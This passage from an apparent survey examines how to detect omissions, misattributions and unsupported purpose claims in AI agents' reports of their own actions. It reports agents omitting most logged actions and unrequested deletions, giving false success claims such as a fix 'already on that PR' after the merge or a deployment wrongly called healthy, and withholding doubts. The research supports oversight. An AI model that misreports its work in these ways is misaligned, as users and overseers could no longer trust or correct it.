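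With up to three alternatives per fact, the method scored between 76.4% and 82.5% on four small models, but much of that came from sensitivity to wording. The researchers also reworded each fact without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect from the scores of the version with one alternative. The corrected scores were 59.1% to 62.4%, no better than reversed entailment.

General language models also struggle when a prompt just asks whether anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what was missing from a text. The models performed poorly, and did worse when there were fewer omissions. Inserting a placeholder at each gap improved their results a lot, which suggests that the difficulty arises because a gap leaves them nothing to attend to.

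The same weakness appears in medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied model judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of an intact note and a flawed version that either lacked one fact or contained one added or altered fact. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with an omission. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did not produce usable detection.

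The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A multi-step version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, and both failed when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else.

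The first half of that procedure is easy for an action log because the log is already a list. Choosing which entries a summary has to cover is harder.

### Scoring against a list of key facts

The usual answer in summarization research is to write down the key facts first. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, define a key fact as a concise sentence with one piece of key information and at most two or three entities. A language model receives the list and the summary, marks each key fact as present or absent, and gives the line numbers of the matching sentences. With $K$ for the list of key facts,

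$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{number of key facts in } K \text{ that the summary contains}}{|K|}$$

so a summary with three of four key facts scores 75%.

Song and colleagues tested this on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with GPT-4 as the model:

| Method | Correlation with human completeness scores |
|---|---|
| Key facts written by people | 0.688 |
| Key facts written by GPT-4 | 0.571 |
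| ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary | 0.484 |
| G-Eval, an overall rating by GPT-4 | 0.314 |

The 0.688 figure has a built-in advantage because the human scores came from the same human-written lists. It measures how well a model can match facts to a summary after people have chosen the facts. The drop to 0.571 roughly indicates how much is lost when the model chooses the facts instead.

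People also find it fairly easy to tell whether a summary contains a particular key fact. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three annotators made this judgment with an agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for judging whether a sentence was faithful. The annotators saw a model's suggestions in both tasks, which may have raised both figures.

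To choose the key facts, Min and colleagues studied what people usually include in summaries of each kind of text. Their categories for meetings include decisions, proposals and opinions. For travel and restaurant bookings, they include the confirmation, price and time. One model proposes key facts and discards any outside the categories, and three models then vote on the rest.

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes an entailment version, a question-answering version, and a single prompt that asks a model for the covered and missing facts together. The single prompt uses the least computation because it skips the separate steps, but its results are less detailed. Judges did badly without an explicit list in Fox and colleagues' study, so the extra steps seem worthwhile when an omission could have serious consequences.

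### Who decides what is key in a log

Scialom and colleagues observe that a buyer and a seller may look for different things in the same contract. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) builds this into the metric with a prompt that describes the reader's role, field and information needs and asks which facts a good summary for that reader should include. For the invoice log, the owner of the files needs to know about the deletion, an accountant needs to know about the change from 410 to 140, and a security reviewer needs to know whether the attachment left the company.

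The agent that did the work is a poor choice to write the list of key facts, because it may leave out the same things again. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false results from web searches, other agents and calculations. The models sometimes questioned a false result in their reasoning, and even included the right answer there, but they rarely warned the user in their final answers. A list of key facts should have included those doubts.

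A rubric written for agent records comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. It has three levels:

- Level 3: information whose absence could change the user's instructions or judgment, such as failures, assumptions, remaining risks and unexpected actions.
- Level 2: information that helps to explain progress.
- Level 1: trivial detail.

In the invoice log, the deletion belongs at level 3 and opening the folder at level 1. In Xu and colleagues' study, a model assigned the levels, and nobody checked them against the judgments of real users. Still, a written rubric is probably much better than none. Kappa was 0.177 when Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical facts without a rubric, and 0.662 with one, although the models and the facts also differed between the two tests.

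### How much coding agents leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 coding sessions, the largest measurement on real logs. They treated the agent's last message in each session as its report and used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split the reports into claims. Of the 20,641 claims, 62.7% described actions, 32.0% described outcomes, and the rest were denials.

They then matched claims to log entries. If a claim named a file or a command, a program matched it to the first entry whose target contained that name. Rules of this kind settled 45.2% of the claims, and a language model handled most of the others. Each claim could match only one entry. Omission is the share of entries that no claim matched:

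$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{log entries that at least one claim matched}}{\text{all log entries}}$$

Across 5,115 sessions, the mean was 0.906 and the median 0.949.

A second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a model can rebuild from the report. The model reads only the report and lists the actions it implies, sorting them into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. A program then scores the list against the log using F1. Suppose a report implies two writes and one command, while the log has ten reads, four writes and six commands. Every listed action matches the log, so precision is 1, but the list covers only 3 of 20 actions, so recall is 0.15 and F1 is $2 \times 1 \times 0.15 / 1.15 = 0.26$. Across 5,289 sessions, the mean F1 was 0.202 and the median 0.143.

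Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an F1 of 0.202 as recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 does not measure the share of actions recovered. If everything the model listed was correct, that score means it recovered about 11% of the actions. This is close to the 9.4% that the reports referred to, so the two measures agree better than they seem to.

Both results depend heavily on length. Because each claim can match only one entry, a report with $c$ claims about a log with $n$ entries cannot have an omission score below $1 - c/n$. With the medians of 4 claims and 59 actions, the floor is

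$$1 - \frac{4}{59} = 0.932$$

The median score of 0.949 corresponds to about three matched actions out of 59, when at most four could have matched, for a score of 0.932. This is only a guide, because the median session by one count may not be the median session by the other. The mean is below 0.932 because four claims can cover a large share of a short log. The authors acknowledge that a report is inevitably shorter than its log and say their finding is how much shorter. But even four perfectly chosen claims would have scored almost as badly.

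Recoverability has a similar limit. If the model lists four actions and all four are right, F1 is $2 \times 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127$. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculate a limit of about 0.13 when explaining why they rejected a symmetric measure for comparing reports with plans. They don't apply this limit to recoverability, where the median of 0.143 is only slightly higher.

The matching introduces errors in both directions. The authors argue that their language model matched claims too loosely, which would make the true omission rate higher than 0.906. However, two other effects make reports look less complete than they are. A claim such as "I renamed the function in all 14 files" covers 14 edits but counts as one, and two claims about the same file can match the same first entry.

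Neither measure reflects which actions are missing. The invoice summary mentions three of the eight entries (the edit, the rename and the email), so its omission score is 0.625. Replacing "It emailed the March sheet to Dana" with "It deleted the April file" would leave the score unchanged. Recoverability has the same weakness, since deleting a folder from the command line and running a test both count as commands.

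The log data could be used to measure how often summaries omit irreversible commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions. That rate would matter more to a user than the average omission rate over every file the agent read. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands.

The abstract also simplifies one result by stating that neither omission nor recoverability depended on whether a session later needed human correction. In the results, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.5) when developers later changed or removed the agent's code, after allowing for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. This difference is about one action in a log of 59, which is too small to warn a user about a bad session.

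### Testing what a reader can learn

Xu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking questions. They had a model write questions about 37 coding tasks from the full records, covering only facts at levels 2 and 3. A second prompt then answered the same questions from different material:

| Material | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| All the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
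| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| Full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of questions correctly, so they could supply the information but had left it out of their reports. The gap between reports and full records was 40.7 points overall, and still 34.8 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed that the repair worked.

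One agent working on the web framework Django found that, with some custom user models, changing a password and then opening the site on another device could cause a server error. The agent's reports did not explain this, and a reader could not have known to ask about it.

The questions don't entirely reflect what users need, because a model chose them and some concern exact identifiers. The researchers therefore had two models label 200 questions for relevance to a supervisor's decisions. The gap was 36.1 points on the questions both models labeled relevant, so trivial questions explain little of it.

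The most common problem was that reports mentioned facts too vaguely. Two people examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. After weighting for how the facts were sampled, one person attributed 55.4% of the failures to vague mentions and 42.1% to facts that the report didn't mention at all. The other attributed 59.2% and 33.7%, respectively. One report referred to a test with a fake database program but did not name the two scripts the agent had written or explain what each was for. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure could count an action described this vaguely as covered.

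Adding a bare mention to the reports made no detectable difference to the answers, but adding the relevant evidence improved them by 18.9 points over the mention alone. In the invoice summary, "changed a cell" is a bare mention, because the user can't tell from it that a total fell from 410 to 140.

Reports can also be improved without making them longer. When a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose by about eight percentage points. At least part of the loss therefore comes from what agents choose to include.

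### Weighting the invoice log

A weighted score can give a deletion more influence than an opened folder. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use one for long answers to questions. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts each rating on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\tilde{r}_k$ and $\tilde{s}_k$ for the rescaled ratings of fact $k$,

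$$\text{imp}_k = \alpha\,\tilde{r}_k + \beta\,\tilde{s}_k, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_k \text{imp}_k\, c_k}{\sum_k \text{imp}_k}$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the text covers the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings.

For an action log, the user's request is the obvious counterpart of the question. In this example, the user asked the agent to correct the March sheet and send it to Dana. The table compares three sets of invented weights: equal weights, weights based on relevance to that request, and weights based on how much a fact would affect what the user does next. The third set replaces salience and follows the idea behind Xu and colleagues' level 3.

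| Key fact | Covered? | Equal | Relevance to request | Effect on next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed a figure in the March sheet. | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The April file got a new name. | Yes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The agent deleted the April file. | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The email to Dana is still a draft. | No | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Coverage** | | **0.50** | **0.56** | **0.30** |
| **Coverage if the summary also reported the deletion** | | **0.75** | **0.56** | **0.70** |

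The same summary scores 0.56 or 0.30 depending on the weights. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, which mixes the last two columns equally, it scores 0.42.

Relevance to the request is the most misleading criterion for weighting actions here, because the actions a user most needs to hear about are often unrelated to the request. Nobody asked the agent to touch the April file, so its deletion gets a rating of 1 and a weight of 0, and reporting it does not improve the summary's score.

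Coverage also depends on how the list of key facts is worded. Splitting the first key fact into "The agent changed a figure" and "The figure was in the March sheet" would raise coverage with equal weights from 0.50 to 0.60 with no change to the summary.

For irreversible actions, it seems better not to average. A program can pick out deletions and forced pushes by their commands, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did, and run the reversed entailment check on each one. This satisfies Dušek and Kasner's condition because it gives an explicit list of the facts the summary must include. Any missing item would trigger a warning, however well the summary covered everything else. This method would still miss a deletion hidden inside a script or an unreported risk like the one in Django.

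## Wrong attributions

The invoice summary attributes the renaming of the April file to the agent, but the user renamed it. An attribution can be wrong about who acted, what they acted on, where information came from, or which version of the work a result belongs to.

The actor may be the user, the agent, a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job) or a background process such as a scheduled backup. A summary that names the wrong actor can lead the user to fix the wrong thing. If a nightly cleanup script deleted a file and the summary attributes the deletion to the agent, the user may restrict the agent's permissions and lose another file the next night. Of the 28 misattributed claims that Yang and colleagues analyzed, 13 were about the wrong object, 3 about the wrong source and 12 about the wrong version or state.

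One case includes both a wrong source and a wrong object. A user supplied the HTML of a card in an app's interface and wanted the card to show the reason for an error, which had appeared only in a tooltip. The agent said that the HTML came from the ModelSelectCard component, but the header and badges in the HTML matched a different component, in the file providers.js. The agent then edited a list on the Settings page, which left the card unchanged, and reported that the reason would "show inline below the model ID" in the card.

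In another case, an agent pushed a fix to a code repository and reported that it was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it is merged into the main code. This one had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code did not contain it. In the similar case of the deployment that an agent wrongly called healthy, later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started.

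A wrong attribution can be hard to tell from a false result claim. In a third case, an agent pushed its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Yang and colleagues count that as overstated success, because the agent had not finished the delivery and its report did not name a place. "Already on that PR" does name one, so a checker can compare it with the log.

### The rename in an entailment check

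With the pronoun replaced, the claim is "The agent renamed the April file." The closest log entry is "The user renames april.xlsx to april_old.xlsx." The two sentences describe the same action on the same file and differ only in the subject, so the NLI model has to reject the claim because of one word. If it doesn't, SummaC passes the claim, since one high score is enough. Giving the model the whole log might make the mistake more likely, because seven of the eight entries begin with "The agent".

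The check also depends on how the log names the actor:

| Premise made from entry 5 | What it shows about the actor |
|---|---|
| The user renames april.xlsx to april_old.xlsx. | The user did it |
| The name of april.xlsx changes to april_old.xlsx. | Nothing, because the template drops the actor |
| Ana renames april.xlsx to april_old.xlsx. | Unclear if the agent works under Ana's account |

With the second or third premise, even a perfect NLI model could only output "neutral". A weaker one may well output "entailment" because everything else in the claim matches. A better template won't help if the original log has no actor field.

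NLI models have trouble with small changes of this kind, as AlignScore did with the misspelled archduchess. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested lightweight error detectors and found that its NLI model missed plausible wrong names in dialogue, such as the wrong director for a film. In summaries, the errors it missed were single altered facts, and the software had cut off the part of the source that contradicted them.

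### The rename in a question-answering check

A question-answering check is well suited to finding a wrong actor if one of its questions is about who performed the action. The example that introduces QAGS is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scores his first try of the season. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield, whom the report mentions because he is retiring. The answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is Moon in the report and Sinfield in the summary.

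The rename claim allows two obvious questions, and only one of them finds the error:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Who renamed the April file? | the agent | the user |
| What did the agent rename? | the April file | april.xlsx |

The second question presupposes the error. A strict answering model would mark it as unanswerable from the log, but the log contains only one rename, so a weaker model will probably return the file from entry 5. If the check then matches the two answers because they refer to the same file, it counts the wrong claim as correct.

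A wrong object or version often has a name similar to the right one's, so word overlap gives it partial credit, as with cells D14 and D41. When Wang and colleagues gave credit only for identical answers, the correlation with human ratings fell from 54.5 to 46.0 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.1, on XSUM. Exact matching is too strict for news, where "Friday" and "Friday afternoon" can both be right, but it makes more sense for commits and full file paths, where a near match usually means a different object.

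Neither check is likely to catch "already on that PR". The log shows a successful push to the pull request's branch, so the claim looks well supported. To find the error, a checker must compare the time of the merge with the time of the fix, and the merge may not be in the log if somebody else merged the pull request.

### What older tests found

Research on news summaries has measured which errors the checks catch, though the best-known results are now several years old. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had annotators sort the errors in 2,250 summaries into seven types. Four of them bear on attribution:

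- Entity error: the wrong person or thing, including cases where the one who acts and the one acted upon trade places.
- Predicate error: the wrong action or relation.
- Circumstance error: the wrong time, place or other detail about the action.
- Coreference error: a pronoun or similar reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing clear.

Entity errors were one of the two most common types in both news collections. The other type was coreference errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and material from outside the article in the XSUM summaries. Several of these categories are still in use, for example in a prompt for judging dialogue summaries in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026).

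"It renamed the April file" could count as an entity error or a coreference error, depending on whether the reader treats the mistake as a wrong actor or a wrong pronoun. FRANK's annotators had similar trouble classifying errors. When all three agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39 on a version of kappa for several raters.

To find out which errors each metric detected, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and measured how the metric's correlation with human ratings changed. FactCC, an entailment check trained on sentences with artificial errors, was the best check for wrong actions, entities and circumstances. QAGS also did relatively well on these errors. But QAGS and FEQA both did better when the test left out coreference errors and errors in the links between statements, so those errors were making their scores less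 accurate. The best check for that group was DAE, which tests each grammatical link between two words, such as the one between "agent" and "renamed". All these correlations were low. After correction for differences between datasets and summarizers, FactCC's overall correlation was 0.20 and QAGS's was 0.06.

A wrong actor or object in an action summary usually has a name that appears elsewhere in the log. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, measured whether such errors are harder to catch than invented names. The table gives the share of faulty summaries that each check flagged, separating wrong noun phrases that came from the article from those that did not:

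| Check | CNN and Daily Mail: from the article | CNN and Daily Mail: invented | XSUM: from the article | XSUM: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 66.1% | 81.8% | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| SummaC, trained | 62.8% | 76.4% | 54.1% | 64.5% |
| QuestEval | 62.8% | 72.3% | 33.2% | 40.6% |
| QAFactEval | 56.3% | 79.1% | 66.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, yes-or-no prompt | 56.3% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 74.2% |

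On CNN and Daily Mail, every check missed more of the errors that reused the article's own words, as one would expect, since the wrong name does appear in the source. On XSUM, however, three of the five checks did slightly or clearly better on those errors. The shares also don't account for false alarms. ChatGPT's share was high, at 83.2%, but its balanced accuracy on XSUM was only 60% to 69%, depending on which summarizers it was judging, so it must have rejected many good summaries too. About 90% of the summaries in this comparison came from systems already out of date in 2022.

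*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) contains 889 pairs of summaries, each made by having a person introduce one small error into a correct summary. Metrics scored between 50% and 70% at separating faulty summaries from correct ones, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 70% to 84% on earlier collections. They had the most trouble with errors built from the article's own material. Some metrics reliably scored the faulty summary in a pair below the correct one but were poor at judging a summary on its own. Being able to rank a pair is of little use for checking an action summary, because the user has only one version.

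### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) ran the clearest recent test of swapped names. They took plain-language summaries of medical abstracts, replaced terms with others from a medical vocabulary, and measured how often each check scored an intact summary above an altered one. The rate was 98.4% for GPT-4o, 89.4% for QAFactEval, 75.9% for AlignScore, 66.0% for QuestEval and 61.7% for SummaC. DAE, the best check for coreference errors in FRANK, was last with 56.8%.

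SummaC probably scored low partly because the intact summaries often explain terms that the abstract does not define, so they look unsupported too. QAFactEval's high score makes sense because its questions are about names. But the new terms came from outside the abstract, which makes this test easier than telling apart a user and an agent who both appear in the log.

Summaries of conversations are a closer parallel. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had a language model summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, then had people mark the errors. They call it speaker misattribution when a summary credits one speaker with the other's words, for example by saying that the assistant found a recipe "yummy" when the human had said so. They also define "wrong linking", which joins the wrong items together. "Roasted potato and beet salad" is an example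 if the original was roasted beets and potato salad. They gave four models a separate prompt for each type of error, with these balanced accuracies at the level of whole summaries:

| Model judge | Speaker misattribution | Wrong linking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7% | 57.5% |

The judges saw a speaker label on every turn of these conversations but still did only moderately well. Stronger models have since replaced all four judges, and Ramnath and colleagues did little to refine their prompts, so a current judge would probably do better.

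Their work also covers summaries that present a speaker's statement as an established fact, a common form of wrong attribution. An example is "The assistant began looking up a recipe" when the assistant had only said that it was doing so. About 21% of the summaries did this. GPT-5 detected it with a balanced accuracy of 78.0%, and the other three models scored between 52% and 57%. In an action summary, the equivalent would be "The tests pass" when the log contains the agent's message that they pass but no test run. A checker that treats the agent's messages as evidence of what happened would accept the claim.

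In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) tested checkers on structured records, each with a subject, a relation and an object, which resemble log entries more than conversations do. To create errors, they replaced one part of a record or swapped its subject and object, leaving the accompanying text unchanged. GPT-5.1 with a prompt reached an F1 of 78.1 in finding the altered records. Small models trained for the task, none with more than 14 billion parameters, reached between 92.3 and 97.1. The trained models had an advantage because their training examples contained errors made in the same way. Still, a program could make similar examples for logs by changing the actor or object in an entry, if it started with descriptions known to be correct.

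### Comparing fields before asking a model

An actor is easier to check as a field than as a word in a sentence. If a program splits the claim into the same fields as the log entry, the mistake is easy to find:

| Field | Claim | Entry 5 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | agent | user | No |
| Operation | rename | rename | Yes |
| Object | april.xlsx | april.xlsx | Yes |

The program can then show the user that, according to the log, someone else renamed the file, which is more helpful than a low score. It has to compare all the fields of one entry together, because "Agent", "rename" and "april.xlsx" all occur in the log, but never in the same entry.

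A recent metric for ordinary summaries can miss errors in summaries of computer actions. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, score names, subject-verb-object relations and quantities separately. The score for names would not reveal the wrong actor, because the agent and the April file are both in the log. The score for relations could, but it counts relations as matching if their meanings are similar enough, and "agent renamed file" may be similar enough to "user renamed file" to pass. The metric also counts quantities as matching if they differ by up to 5%, which allows for rounding in a news summary but would treat network ports 8080 and 8081 as the same.

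Identifiers should therefore match exactly, and a program can check this before any model is used. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini accepted a claim that the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, is 11777, when it is 11779. A simple check rejected the claim because the place and the wrong number never appeared together in a large collection of text. For a log, the program would count entries that contain the claimed actor, operation and object. Counting entries that match only the actor and the file would not be enough, because the entry for the agent deleting the April file would also match a false claim that it did something else to that file.

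Before exact matching can work, a model will usually have to translate "the April file" into april.xlsx. It may choose the wrong file if two folders each contain an april.xlsx, so the checker should use full paths and show the user which file it chose. It also has to follow renames.

The version should have its own field. Yang and colleagues recommend that reports name the exact version a claim concerns, and that reviewers compare it with the latest commit on the pull request or the deployed version. This comparison would have exposed the false claim about the healthy deployment, because the health result listed an older commit. If the log doesn't record the version, the checker can look it up in the repository, though that tests the claim's truth rather than its faithfulness to the log.

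The checker has to resolve pronouns before splitting the summary into sentences, while the previous sentence is still available. In the invoice summary, "it" clearly means the agent. After a sentence about an agent and a sub-agent, "it" could mean either, and the checker should report the ambiguity instead of choosing the actor that makes the claim true.

Some claims name no actor. "The April file was renamed" is faithful to entry 5, so both kinds of check should pass it, but most people reading a report on an agent's work will assume that the agent renamed it. A field comparison would detect the missing actor, and a program could add "by the user" from the log before anyone reads the summary.

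## Claims about purpose and success

A log can record who acted, but it rarely records why. Entry 3 of the invoice log shows that the agent changed cell D14 from 410 to 140, but none of the eight entries gives a reason. Logs also record results, but mostly those of single commands, which can finish without an error and still leave the user's problem unsolved. Because logs often lack the evidence to settle claims about purpose and success, a better NLI model would help less with these claims than with wrong attributions.

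### A purpose claim under both checks

The claim that the agent changed the cell to correct a typing error competes with other explanations that fit the same log:

| Claimed purpose of the change | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| To correct a typing error | Rejects | Accepts |
| To enter a corrected figure from another document | Rejects | Probably accepts |
| To make an invoice look smaller | Rejects | Probably rejects |

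A strict entailment check accepts a claim only if it holds in every situation that could have produced the log. Any of these purposes could have led to the same eight entries, so the check rejects all of them, including the true one. It would also reject almost any other claim about purpose, even sensible ones, and users would soon ignore its warnings.

A lenient check accepts whatever a reasonable reader would guess. The swapped digits are some evidence of a typing error, but the check accepts that explanation mostly because of general knowledge that slips are common and fraud is rare. An agent that had falsified the invoice would also pass by giving this explanation.

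The result of a question-answering check depends on how freely the answering model may guess. QAGS should reject the claim, because the log doesn't answer its question about what the agent corrected. Newer versions, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues, can include the question "Why did the agent change the cell?" and use a general language model to answer it. That model might compare 410 with 140 and answer "to fix swapped digits", which agrees with the summary. The claim would then pass because two models had made the same guess.

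### Plausible additions in medicine and conversation

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested an entailment check on summaries of clinical trials. Three language models summarized 200 trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers such as insurers. Williams prompted them to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of inferring it. An NLI model then estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each summary sentence, and the average was the summary's score. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects, including numerical accuracy and freedom from unsupported claims.

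Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average rating of 1.55. The NLI scores had a rank correlation of 0.304 with the human ratings overall, but only −0.058 with the ratings for unsupported claims, the weakest result for any aspect.

According to Williams, a plausible addition can receive a normal entailment score because it doesn't contradict the record. For example, a summary might explain how a drug works when the trial record doesn't cover this. But an NLI model should label a sentence "neutral" if the record neither supports nor contradicts it, so a normal score here is the model's mistake rather than a limit of entailment itself.

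Another possible cause is that the check gave low scores to most sentences, presumably including many that the record supported, and so couldn't single out the unsupported claims. The average entailment probability was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which language model wrote the summaries. Also, with only 51 summaries, a correlation of −0.058 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.22.

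Plausible guesses are also common in summaries of conversations. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call them circumstantial inferences, meaning statements that indirect evidence suggests but nobody in the conversation makes. In one example, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and a model's summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, though Peyton could just as well be Cameron's spouse. These inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by the language models GPT-4 and Alpaca, but only 1% of the errors by BART, an older summarizer. Older systems made more errors in total.

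The researchers also tested whether automatic checks could tell consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Check | Older summarizers | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| SummaC, trained | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| QuestEval | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| QAFactEval | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| ChatGPT, one yes-or-no prompt | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| ChatGPT, one prompt for each type of error | 75.6% | 70.3% |

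Both kinds of traditional check performed at or below chance. The accuracies below 50% look suspicious, since reversing QAFactEval's verdicts would raise its accuracy from 39.8% to 60.2%. The paper describes scores above the cut-off as signs of an error, although all four metrics give higher scores to more consistent summaries. If the calculation followed that description, these results understate the metrics' accuracy.

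The best method gave ChatGPT a definition of each type of error, including circumstantial inference, and asked it to list examples in the summary. In a second prompt, ChatGPT rated the evidence for each phrase from 1 to 5, and the method dropped any phrase with full support. ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2024, but asking separately about unstated inferences still seems sensible, because a single question about consistency doesn't specify whether a reasonable guess counts as an error.

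Ferracane and colleagues don't think such guesses are always wrong. People in a conversation leave out what they both know, so a summary for an outsider may need to include it. The seriousness of a guess also depends on its subject. Inferring from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is more serious than inferring a family relationship. In an action summary, a wrong guess about why the user renamed a file would probably do little harm. But if the summary described the deletion of april_old.xlsx as routine cleanup, the user might not look for the missing file.

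### When two descriptions name the same goal

Checking a purpose claim against a known purpose requires a rule for when two descriptions describe the same goal. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*. They showed people and models recordings of sessions on websites and Android phones and asked them to work out the user's goal. Each recording came from someone carrying out an assigned task, so the researchers could compare the answers with that task.

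Under their criterion, task description $A$ satisfies task description $B$ if every reasonable trajectory (a sequence of screens and actions) that fulfills $A$ also fulfills $B$. With $T(A)$ for the set of reasonable trajectories that fulfill $A$,

$$A \text{ satisfies } B \iff T(A) \subseteq T(B)$$

Anyone who buys the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh has bought a train ticket to Edinburgh, so the specific task satisfies the general one. The reverse isn't true, because somebody could buy a later ticket. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and they match partially if only one does.

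The criterion works like entailment between goals, except that it also depends on the software. For example, "Find a large dining table" and "Find a dining table for 10-12 people" match on a website that classifies tables of that size as large, though neither phrase implies the other in general.

By this criterion, the invoice log doesn't establish the purpose. Its entries are compatible with both "correct a typing error in D14" and "enter the supplier's revised figure in D14", and neither task satisfies the other, since there can be a typing error without a revised figure or a revised figure without a typing error.

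People applied the criterion consistently. Three authors judged 50 sessions from each dataset. Their agreement on whether a trajectory fulfilled a description had a kappa of 0.79 on the web and 0.91 on Android. For whether one description satisfied another, kappa was 0.77 and 0.86. They also tried GPT-4o as an automatic judge, and its agreement with the human verdicts had a kappa of only 0.48, but it is now an old model.

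Working out the goal from the recording was harder. Two people who had not seen the datasets each described the goals of 50 web sessions and 50 Android sessions, and the researchers also judged GPT-4's answers on a larger sample:

| Comparison | Web | Android |
|---|---|---|
| A person's description matches the recorded goal | 80% | 76% |
| The two people's descriptions match each other | 81% | 94% |
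| GPT-4's description matches the recorded goal | 44% | 59% |
| The trajectory fulfills GPT-4's description | 86% | 78% |

On Android, the two people agreed with each other much more often than with the recorded goal. Some goals left no trace in the recordings. When the task was to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on, the recording showed only a visit to the settings, so they described the goal as viewing the settings. In a web session, the task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The user booked the only one, which was also the cheapest truck on the list, and both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck.

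High agreement between annotators is weak evidence that they have identified the right purpose. If two people read the invoice log and both conclude that the agent was fixing a typing error, they may share the same assumption. A metric that agreed with them would look accurate even if the log contained no evidence for that purpose.

GPT-4 showed the same gap on the web, where 86% of its descriptions fitted what the user had done but only 44% matched the user's goal. Many of those that didn't match the goal were too general, such as descriptions of where the user navigated. A check that tests only whether a stated purpose fits the log would accept nearly twice as many descriptions as it should.

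### Keeping guesses apart from observations

Several of the same researchers later looked for ways to make small models guess less. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, split the work into two stages:

1. A model describes each step, using the screens before and after it for context. It lists relevant details on the screen and the user's actions, and puts any guess about the user's aim in a separate field called "speculative intent".
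2. A program discards the speculative field. A second model reads the remaining descriptions in order and writes the overall goal.

When the researchers asked for short descriptions, the model left out important details, and when they asked for full descriptions that included the user's aim, its output contained too much speculation. Putting the guesses in a separate field solved this by making them easy to remove.

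The second model at first learned to invent details, because its training examples paired incomplete step descriptions with complete goals, which often contained facts that the descriptions lacked. Cohen and colleagues had a language model remove those facts from the training goals. On web sessions, this raised precision, the share of predicted facts that were in the true goal, from 0.756 to 0.814. Recall, the share of the goal's facts that the model found, fell from 0.773 to 0.746. A log summarizer trained on human-written summaries could also learn to invent details, because people often know purposes that the log doesn't contain.

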